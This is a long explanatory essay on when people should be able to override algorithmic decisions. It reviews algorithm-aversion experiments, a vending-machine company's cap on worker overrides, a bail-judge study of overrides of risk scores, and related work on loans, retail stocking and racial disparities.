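In all these experiments, people changed the model's forecasts after it had produced them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this outcome control, meaning the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions. They distinguish it from process control, meaning control over how the tool is developed. Outcome control is mostly override, while process control is a form of steering, since a choice about training affects every forecast that follows.

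The researchers repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and added conditions with process control. In some of these, people could choose the algorithm that would learn from the data, and in others they could change which factors it would use as inputs. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the inputs did not. Combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone, which fits the earlier finding that people want some control but not necessarily more.

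It is unclear why the choice of inputs failed. It might be expected to appeal more than the choice of training algorithm, because most people have an opinion on whether family income should count in a forecast of exam results and few have one on training algorithms. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises earlier research on business forecasting, which suggests that people who can select a model and its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they do not always pick the best. If that holds more widely, letting people make a single choice at the start could harm accuracy less than giving them 20 separate chances to edit.

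In the 2023 follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng describes the replication's results on outcome control as only partly confirming the earlier ones. The team ran its studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short tasks for pay, and had difficulty reproducing results there. Together with the bike study, this suggests that permission to edit raises uptake, but that the size of the effect may depend on who takes part.

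### Giving up control for better results

People may value control and still give it up for something they want more. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured this trade-off in three experiments with 211, 210 and 210 participants. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and said whether they would prefer an algorithm or a human expert to handle it. The researchers varied the expected return each offered (3 or 21 percent) and whether the participant would have the final say, which in this experiment meant only a veto over the advice.

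Participants gave their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). When the algorithm offered the higher return, the average rose from 2.57 to 4.97. When it offered the final say, the average rose only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, each participant received £1 to invest, and the offer of control had no significant effect. People showed no significant preference for the human or the algorithm as such in either experiment.

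In the third experiment, participants imagined a dating service that would choose a date for them with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. This time, control mattered more than accuracy. Having the final say raised the average preference for the algorithm from 2.66 to 4.36, while higher accuracy raised it from 2.89 to 4.19. Overall, people leaned slightly towards the human expert.

So the value of control seems to depend on the decision. Most people want the same thing from an investment, but someone who is happy to let a machine buy shares may not want it to choose their dates. The comparison also depends on the numbers that the researchers picked. Control might have mattered more if the choice had been between returns of 9 and 10 percent instead of 3 and 21 percent. The dating experiment was also entirely hypothetical. Control had a small effect on imaginary investments and no detectable effect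 on real ones, so its effect on real dates could be smaller too.

### What one session can show

These experiments give good evidence of how a control affects people's first choice. Uptake increased among both students and online workers, and whether the forecasts were of test scores, airline passengers or rental bikes.

It is unclear how much people cared about the result. In the online studies by Dietvorst and colleagues that used the maths test, the largest accuracy bonus in a round was 50 cents. A person with an average error of 18.2 percentiles earned 20 cents, and one with an error of 24.5 earned 10. Some participants may have turned down the model because they enjoyed making the forecasts themselves enough to give up 10 cents, which would be a reasonable choice. In the laboratory, where the same difference in accuracy was worth a dollar, even fewer people accepted a model that they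 could not change. But the laboratory participants were younger and the setting was different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of money.

The participants also risked only their bonus. Their forecasts did not affect any student's college place, and they did not have to defend an override to a manager or explain to a parent why they had followed a computer. Such pressures could make people rely on an algorithm more or less. Professionals may have more useful knowledge than students in a laboratory, but also more pride in their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues write that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

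The experiments were also short. Even the study with two rounds covered only 20 forecasts, and people chose their method for the second round in the same sitting as the first. Someone who uses the same model for a year may learn which cases it gets wrong and make better changes, or may stop checking its forecasts. People might also come to like a cap of 2 percentiles less once they noticed how little it let them change.

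Finally, employers seldom let staff choose whether to use a system, which is the choice that the 32 and 76 percent figures measure. They install it and expect staff to use it. If staff do, letting them edit its forecasts can't improve accuracy by raising uptake, so the effect depends entirely on whether their edits are good. If staff quietly ignore the system, as many of the professional forecasters in the surveys that Dietvorst and colleagues cite seem to do, giving them a small amount of control could still improve accuracy overall.

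## A vending machine company that limited its workers' overrides

Employers can't learn from laboratory experiments whether limiting overrides helps people who do the same job every day and have information the algorithm lacks. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells about 4,000 products. Zhao's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a conference talk about the experiment in October 2024, so the experiment predates the paper.

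### What the algorithm and the workers know

A restocking algorithm has to balance the sales lost when a slot is empty against the money tied up in excess products, which may expire. *Optimal Replenishment Policies for Industrial Vending Machines* (2025) describes a typical calculation for machines that dispense supplies such as safety gloves. It uses each item's average daily demand, the number of units that fit in its slot, and the cost of running out. To test the method on a year of records from 30 machines, the researchers divided each item's yearly total by 365 to get daily demand and used its price as the cost of running out. Drinks and snacks are more complicated to restock. In *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of 20 machines, products expire after 30 or 90 days, orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and staff visits cost 35 yuan per machine per day.

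The textbook rule for a single delivery is to choose the quantity q for which

P(demand ≤ q) = u / (u + o),

where u is the profit lost when one unit is missing and o is the cost of one unit left over. If a missing snack loses 2 yuan and a leftover one costs 0.5, the right side is 0.8, so the machine should hold enough to meet demand four times out of five.

The estimate of demand comes from past data, so it may miss something a worker on the spot knows, such as that a student dormitory is about to empty for the holidays. Studies of other retailers suggest that such knowledge matters. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, managers of Chinese shops used a system that forecast demand from average recent sales. They often ordered popular items early or in larger amounts, and said in interviews that they expected demand to rise in ways the system had not yet detected. According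 to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), buyers at an American car parts retailer can similarly learn from manufacturers how a new part is selling.

Workers can also override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to demand. A worker who cuts an order may know that fewer people will want the product, or may just want fewer crates to carry. In an earlier experiment, described in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi gave workers at a Japanese drinks vending business advice on which products to stock. The workers had incentives to increase sales but were still reluctant to follow the advice. They mainly blamed the extra work, according to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2022).

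### The three groups

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to three conditions. In the third, the company limited downward overrides, in which a worker put less of a product in the machine than the algorithm ordered.

| Condition | Effect on inventory | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

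Unrestricted overrides probably lost the company money. Suppose a machine holds stock worth 1,000 yuan and sells 1,000 yuan of products a week at a profit margin of 30 percent. A 1.19 percent drop in sales would cost about 3.6 yuan of profit a week. The stock would fall by 19.5 yuan, so to break even the company would have to save about 18 percent of that amount each week in spoilage, storage and interest. That might be possible with fresh sandwiches but is hard to imagine with canned drinks.

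The limited group achieved about two thirds of the inventory reduction without the loss of sales, though a small fall in sales could have gone undetected.

Workers may cut orders too far because sales records understate demand, not because they are lazy. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* studies this mistake, called censorship bias. If a shelf holds ten cartons of milk and all ten sell, the records show demand of ten, even if fifteen people wanted one. A manager who trusts the records may order too little and run out again. An algorithm that learns from recorded sales can make the same mistake. If a worker's cut lowers sales, the algorithm can treat this as weak demand and make the next order smaller too, so a one-off override unintentionally steers later orders.

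### How a limit might improve the choices

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation selective filtering. Workers who can change everything have little reason to compare one override with another, but workers limited to two overrides per machine have to choose, ideally picking the products where their private information makes the most difference.

For example, suppose a worker wants to cut the orders for six products in one machine. Listed from the cut the worker is most sure of to the least, they would change the company's profit by +9, +6, −2, −4, −5 and −7 yuan. Making all six cuts would lose 3 yuan, while making only the first two would gain 15. Making two at random would lose 1 yuan on average. A limit therefore reduces the loss even when workers choose at random, because they make fewer bad changes, but it turns the loss into a gain only if they choose well.

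If the limited group had made fewer overrides of the same average quality, its sales should have fallen roughly in proportion to its inventory, by about 0.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues found no harm to sales, which is rough evidence that the overrides were also better.

They test this more directly by estimating a local average treatment effect, which here means the effect on the products that workers actually overrode. Comparing those products with the rest would be misleading, because workers may pick products whose sales are already falling. The standard method uses the random assignment instead:

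effect per override = (average sales with overrides allowed − average sales without) / (share of orders overridden with permission − share overridden without).

If workers who could override freely changed a tenth of all orders, a 1.19 percent fall in average sales would mean a fall of about 12 percent for the average overridden product. A similar calculation for the limited group shows whether each of its overrides reduced sales less. Zhao and colleagues report that this analysis confirmed that workers under the limit chose better products to override.

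The method assumes that permission to override affects sales only through the overrides. This assumption could fail if workers with more freedom also arranged the machine more carefully. Substitution between products could also be a problem for the method. A customer who finds the cola sold out may buy lemonade, so overriding one product can raise the sales of another that the worker left alone.

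Dietvorst and colleagues came to prefer limits on the size of changes, but a limit on how many changes workers can make is better for those with private information, because they can still make a large change.

### Who made the best use of it

The gains were largest among experienced workers, for products with high incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing. These findings fit the proposed mechanism. Experienced workers have had more time to learn what sells at each site. Strong incentives give workers more reason to use their two overrides to respond to demand rather than for convenience. Past sales are a poor guide to demand for a product that is still catching on. A limit makes people rank their overrides, but not necessarily by what is good for the company. A worker whose first priority is to avoid carrying heavy bottles may use both overrides for that.

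Zhao and colleagues also simulated a personalised policy instead of a uniform limit, and estimated that it would increase the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 percent. No workers have used this policy. Such simulations often overestimate the benefit, because some of the differences between people that they rely on are due to chance, and workers may change their behaviour when they learn that a colleague has more freedom. The 9.1 percent figure is for the probability of a sale, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.19 percent fall in sales.

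A uniform limit was at least easy to introduce, because the company did not have to redesign its algorithm, show workers more information or train them. It would still have to check the limit over time, since experienced workers might start treating two overrides as a quota to use up.

### Other restrictions at work

A company can also block the overrides it expects to do harm. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 700,000 products at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. In the first, described in *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, the company forecast the profit margin under the managers' changes and blocked those it expected to perform poorly, and profits rose significantly. The supermarket study proposes a similar rule. Its data analysis indicates that blocking the downward changes most prone to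 censorship bias would make products run out less often, with a reasonable amount of extra stock.

Blocking selected overrides lets a manager make twenty good changes, which a numerical limit would prevent. But the company must predict which changes are bad, and its predictions may be least accurate when the manager knows something unusual. With a limit of two overrides, the worker decides which changes are worth making.

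Amazon seems to be moving towards tighter control. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider investigation, managers repeatedly overrode, disabled or avoided software that recommends where to move workers. Internal plans made "hard enforcement" a goal for 2026. Managers complained that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns. They also complained that it ignored differences in individual workers' skills, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Amazon's spokespeople replied that the complaints reflected the experience of only a few managers.

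Amazon's high override rate could mean that managers protected their own areas from losing staff at the expense of the whole warehouse, or that they spotted real errors. A company could find out which by giving different groups different amounts of freedom to override, as the vending retailer did. If it enforces the software's recommendations everywhere, it loses that comparison. Some managers had already found loopholes to add staff hours, so under a strict rule, managers might keep overriding the software in ways the log doesn't record.

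When Kawaguchi had the algorithm take the Japanese vending workers' own forecasts into account, they became more willing to follow its advice. This is steering, and it suits knowledge that workers can express as a number. A worker who expects to sell 50 bottles can enter that forecast for the algorithm to weigh against past sales, instead of rejecting the order afterwards.

### Loan officers and car parts managers

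A lending experiment found that people can become more selective about overriding an algorithm without any limit on how often they do it. Tian Lu of Arizona State University described the experiment in 2026 in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, so loan evaluators usually did best to follow it. They improved decisions in the few cases where they corrected its mistakes, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

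The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who could see them did not disagree with it substantially more often, but they chose better when to disagree. The useful signal was an apparent contradiction in the algorithm's reasoning, such as a recommendation to reject an applicant alongside a highlighted record of repaying every loan on time. According to Lu, outcomes improved only when evaluators intervened because of identifiable signals like this rather than on intuition.

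Lu separates two kinds of error. Approving someone who later defaults costs the lender money, while rejecting someone who would have repaid harms the applicant and loses the lender a good customer. The evaluators reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The override rate hardly changed, so a lender that looked only at that rate would have missed the improvement.

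The graphs in the bike rental experiment showed only how the model worked in general, but a loan evaluator needs to know what is odd about the recommendation for a particular applicant. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment also had nothing to show them what was odd about a particular recommendation.

Managers at a car parts retailer were much less selective. Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers describe their study in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode about 48 percent of recommendations. In 38 percent of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably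 shouldn't have, and in another 10 percent they accepted its recommendation when they might have improved on it.

These figures make it possible to estimate the rest. Out of every 100 decisions:

| | Model probably right | Model probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode | 38 | 10 |
| Manager left it alone | 43 | 10 |

The numbers add up to 101 because of rounding. About 10 of the 48 overrides, or 21 percent, corrected an error. The model was wrong in about 20 percent of all decisions, so the managers did little better than they would have by reversing recommendations at random. Without the overrides, there would have been about 20 errors per 100 decisions instead of 48. The managers' record is very close to Karl's in the earlier example. These figures are estimates, since nobody can be sure how well a part would have sold in a shop that did not stock it.

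Choi and colleagues are more positive about the managers, with good reason for some products. They found that overrides improved decisions about new parts, for which the model had little history, and about parts with volatile demand. Managers were more likely to override where it helped, but only slightly. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48 percent of recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50 percent for the new one. A limit might have made them save their overrides for products where they had an advantage.

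A limit on overrides would not have removed the pressure from shop owners. Managers said that the owners of independent shops watched their cash more closely and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers overrode recommendations for independent and company-owned shops about equally often, but 37 percent of the overrides for independent shops were downward, compared with 7 percent for company-owned ones. Many of the parts they removed would probably have sold. Managers with only two overrides per shop might still use both to please the owner. The researchers suggest changing the incentives instead, for example by selling on consignment, so that an owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it.

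### When each case is a person

A vending company can accept a bad order for crisps if better orders for drinks make up for it, but people have no such reason to accept a wrong decision about themselves. Suppose a benefits officer may override two refusals a day and has used both when they find a third that is clearly wrong. The third claimant loses the money only because two other people came first. The officer also can't compare the whole day's cases in advance, so they might let a doubtful refusal stand in the morning to save an override in case a worse one arrives in the afternoon.

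A strict limit would also be hard to reconcile with European rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines human oversight as including the ability to intervene if necessary, and the officer can no longer do so after the second override. The third refusal would then look much like a decision based solely on automated processing, which the GDPR restricts. The AI Act requires that overseers can override an output, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". A government could therefore argue that a limit is proportionate if it prevents more errors than it causes, but it would have to explain this to the third claimant.

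Unlimited overrides can harm people too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most evidence shows people failing to provide the protection policymakers expect, and that the promise of oversight creates a false sense of security. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If a limit on overrides prevented many wrongful refusals and left only a few uncorrected, rejecting it on principle would also harm people.

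But an organisation can make reviewers choose their overrides carefully without denying anyone the chance of one. After two overrides, for example, the officer might need a colleague's agreement for the third. This takes time, and too much paperwork could discourage officers from correcting errors at all. The extra check could also apply in one direction only, as the vending limit did. Officers could freely reverse a refusal but would need a second signature to take away a benefit that the algorithm had granted. This works less well when there isn't enough for everyone, as with council flats, because moving one family up the list pushes another down.

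The lending experiment is a better model for such decisions than the vending one. Its evaluators became more selective because they could see why the algorithm made its recommendation, and they corrected wrongful rejections without having to limit how many.

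## Judges who depart from bail risk scores

In the United States, a judge's bail decision determines whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The main question is whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit another crime, and many courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of that risk. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

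### What the score predicts and recommends

The city's algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions, pending charges and whether the person is on probation. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a recommendation. The rule recommends release without conditions for about a quarter of defendants and release with regular check-ins for about 60 percent. It recommends detention for the other 16 percent, who have the top score for a new arrest.

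The judge sees all this in a short report, along with facts the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from court staff. The judge can then depart from the recommendation with a harsh override, which detains someone the algorithm would release, or a lenient override, which releases someone it would detain.

| Algorithm recommends | Share of cases | How often judges override |
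|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detention | 16% | 54% |
| Either | 100% | 18% |

Some harsh overrides may have been unintentional. Judges can also set money bail, which typically requires a 10 percent deposit, and the study counts anyone who does not pay as detained. If a judge sets bail at $5,000 believing the defendant can find $500, and the defendant can't, the study counts the decision as an override of the algorithm.

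Judges rejected more than half of the detention recommendations. The recommendations still had some influence, as release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it by comparing cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm advised it.

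Judges can also override risk scores so often that a policy requiring their use has little effect. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that after Kentucky introduced such a requirement in 2011, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. The share of defendants actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then gradually fell back.

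### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court eventually learns whether that person misbehaved. It never learns how someone detained against that advice would have behaved if released, so a judge can wrongly detain people for a whole career without seeing any of these mistakes.

Researchers can't tell how detained people would have behaved by looking only at released people with the same scores. Judges may have released the safer ones based on facts the algorithm lacks, in which case the people they detained were riskier than their scores suggest. To see how much this matters, Angelova and colleagues calculated the results under two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained people would have misbehaved and that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

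Differences in strictness also make judges hard to compare. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will probably see less misconduct among them than one who releases nearly everybody, even if the second judge is better at telling who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants, the algorithm releases the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does performs equally well in this comparison, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

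### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The researchers still needed to know how the algorithm's 85 percent would have behaved, including those whom judges had detained. They used the fact that chance largely determines which judge gets a case. The court runs day and night with rotating judges, so defendants from the same time and place are spread among them almost at random. Each judge's defendants should then be similar on average, and the results of lenient judges can fill in what is missing for strict ones. The method has three steps:

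1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share of these people whom the judge released against the misconduct rate among them. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Its height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
2. Repeat this for other cutoffs. The estimates together show how the algorithm would have done at each release rate from about 70 to 100 percent.
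3. For each judge, subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive difference means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each judge gets 1,000 defendants, 800 of them with low scores. Judge Novak releases 80 percent of the low scorers, and 10 percent of those released misbehave. Judge Reyes releases 90 percent, and 12.5 percent misbehave. The misconduct rate rises 2.5 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so it would be about 15 percent, or 120 people, if a judge released all 800. Suppose the same calculation for all 1,000 defendants gives 17 percent, or 170 people.

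Two other judges, Amin and Price, each release 800 of their 1,000 defendants, but not the 800 with the lowest scores.

| Who picks the 800 to release | Released people who misbehave | Misconduct rate | Detained people who would have misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 120 | 15% | 50 |
| Random draw | 136 | 17% | 34 |
| Judge Amin | 96 | 12% | 74 |
| Judge Price | 144 | 18% | 26 |

Amin beats the algorithm by 3 percentage points. Price does worse than detaining people at random, because the 200 people Price detained were safer on average than the 800 Price released. Nobody could have learned this from Price's cases alone, because the figure of 26 is estimated using the behavior of other judges' defendants.

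### Most judges did worse

Using real bail decisions, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

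They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a random draw, but this figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half or close to all.

The judges' choices of whom to detain seem to have prevented surprisingly little misconduct. Among the people they released, 15.9 percent misbehaved, but the estimated rate for all defendants, had everyone been released, is only 14.7 percent. Given the overall release rate of 83 percent, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained people would have misbehaved, which would mean that the judges were on average detaining the safer defendants. That inference is uncertain because the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point and relies on extending a line beyond the release rates of most judges. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total number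 of people who misbehaved, because more people would have been free.

The main result is more robust than this one. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The city's tool is a simple points system, and the share rose to 95 percent when the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine learning model.

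The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck could explain a few good records, as it could for the people who beat the model in the bike rental experiment, but here the researchers could test for it by comparing the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half averaged 0.69 points above it in the second, so most of the difference persisted.

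The researchers measured fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group, though they did not eliminate the gap.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them. The researchers therefore split them into a weaker group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group containing everyone else. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to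 be in the stronger group.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm lacks. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely than stronger judges to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict it. The researchers also built models that imitated each group's usual decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. Stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while weaker judges did worse than theirs. Weaker judges would therefore have made better decisions by following their usual pattern than by reacting to the particulars of each case.

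Judges' decisions were also affected by other defendants' cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while out on bail, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants in unrelated cases over their next four shifts. Stronger judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and too small to detect for white defendants. The misconduct rate among released people barely changed, so the extra detentions did not make the judges' choices noticeably more accurate.

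In a survey of 28 of the judges, stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford, and weaker judges gave more weight to race. Their decisions showed similar differences, with weaker judges setting money bail more often and stronger judges more often requiring supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

This last difference may explain part of the stronger judges' advantage. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even without being better at predicting misconduct when choosing whom to release. The algorithm chooses only between release and detention, so it leaves out these measures.

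### Who should be able to override

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight is right everywhere, because its effect depends on who oversees the algorithm. Skilled judges can improve on the algorithm, while most of the others might do better to follow it strictly. The researchers leave open how to constrain the least skilled judges.

Letting only the good judges override would be hard. Even with more than three years of data, the researchers could not reliably measure each judge's performance. A new judge would have no record, and a small court might never collect enough cases. A cap on overrides, like the vending company's, would avoid ranking judges, but it would also stop the best ones from correcting errors.

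The researchers also suggest that courts could help judges improve by teaching them which facts are worth considering and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who went on to misbehave. This feedback would leave out everyone the judges wrongly detained, so it might make them too strict. Another option is to add the facts that stronger judges find useful, such as addiction or mental illness, to the algorithm. This would turn good overrides into a form of steering, because one judge's insight could improve the score for every defendant.

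Public pressure seems less promising. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they are unlikely to hear about someone who was jailed unnecessarily.

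### Risk scores and racial disparity

People may respond to a risk score differently depending on the defendant's race, even if the score itself treats racial groups alike. Green and Chen tested this with 554 online participants, who each estimated the risk that 25 real defendants would break the terms of their release. Only some of the participants saw a risk score. Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone. Their false alarm rate was 17.7 percent without the score and 14.8 percent with it, compared with 10.1 percent for the score alone. More confident participants also tended to make worse predictions.

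To measure how far the score moved people's estimates, Green and Chen calculated, for each defendant,

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for Black and white defendants alike. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. People were therefore readier to accept bad news about Black defendants.

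Their departures from the score followed a similar pattern:

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

People departed from the score in 59.2 percent of cases for both racial groups, but the direction of the departures differed. An audit that compared only override rates by race would have missed this difference. Once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' records, race no longer predicted these departures. Participants were raising their estimates for people with many previous arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted. Black defendants had more of these on average, so counting them twice hurt Black defendants more.

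A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In a second experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had some participants estimate risk and others decide whom to detain. This let them separate changes in how risky a defendant seemed from changes in how people acted on a given level of risk. Seeing the score reduced detention from 44.5 to 42.1 percent overall, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

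The gap grew partly because participants who saw the score gave more weight to risk. They became less likely to detain a defendant whose risk seemed to be 30 percent and more likely to detain one whose risk seemed to be 60 percent. They did not seem to notice this, and they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who did not see the score.

The participants in both experiments were online workers, not judges, and the evidence from real courts is mixed. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and punished Black and Latino ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a field experiment with a real judge. In its preliminary data, providing a risk score had little overall effect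 on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences, though it seemed to widen an existing gap between men and women.

### Advice before or after judgement

Bail judges see the algorithm's recommendation before they decide, which makes automation bias a concern. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forming a judgement before seeing an AI's assessment would reduce this bias. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

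Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. In the third case, where the AI's advice was wrong, 66.2 percent of them judged correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the advice. Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the advice and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2 percent then gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group on the same task, a difference that could be due to chance.

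When the AI made a clear error, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted its assessment, while 58 gave the correct answer. The other 67 chose "medium", the most common response, which was between the AI's answer and the correct one.

A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave similar results. People who judged a case before seeing wrong advice made judgments closer to what the evidence suggested, but when they later had to confirm or change the advice, they were no more accurate than the others. However, Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on bail predictions in which people did best when they made an estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's.

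If the first judgement is often better than the revised one, a court should at least record it. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. This would take more staff only for the disputed cases, which would be 18 percent of all cases at the bail judges' override rate.

### What a bail hearing is for

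All these comparisons judge bail decisions only by how accurately they predict misconduct. Green and Chen point out that pretrial decisions are also meant to protect defendants' liberty, let them prepare a proper defence, and spare them and their families hardship. Suppose a judge can release only one of two people, a single mother with a 20 percent risk of missing court or a man without dependants whose risk is 15 percent. Releasing the mother counts as a mistake in a study of accuracy, yet many people would consider it the better decision.

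The method that Angelova and colleagues used answers part of this objection. It compares judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so it measures only the choice of whom to release and does not penalize a judge who releases more people out of greater concern for liberty. On that choice, the researchers reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who favors the mother for her children's sake is not following the law, though the decision may be kind.

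They also checked whether other aims could explain the results. Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but 91 percent still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Within groups of defendants of the same race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse. None of these checks directly covers family hardship, so some apparent errors may have been acts of mercy. But mercy doesn't seem to explain why judges would be stricter with unconnected defendants after hearing about a violent crime.

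The objection is stronger where the law recognises several aims. In sentencing, judges may consider more than the risk of another offence, and Angelova and colleagues accept that this makes their comparison difficult to apply there. Even for bail, someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* suggests that the score's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a community gives enough weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A judge who overrides many recommendations to detain may disagree with the designers about how much weight to give prevention, and better predictions would not settle that disagreement.

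The city's procedure also gave judges little chance to learn anything the report left out. They usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. A judge who had asked might have learned, for example, that a defendant missed an earlier court date because of a hospital stay, which is directly relevant to the risk of missing the next one.

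## Australia's aged care algorithm, which assessors cannot override

In Australian aged care, a trained assessor interviews an older person, usually at home, and where possible watches them do everyday tasks. An algorithm then determines how much government funding the person can get for care at home, and the assessor may not change the result even if they think it is plainly wrong. The bail judges, by contrast, could override the algorithm but typically asked the defendant no questions.

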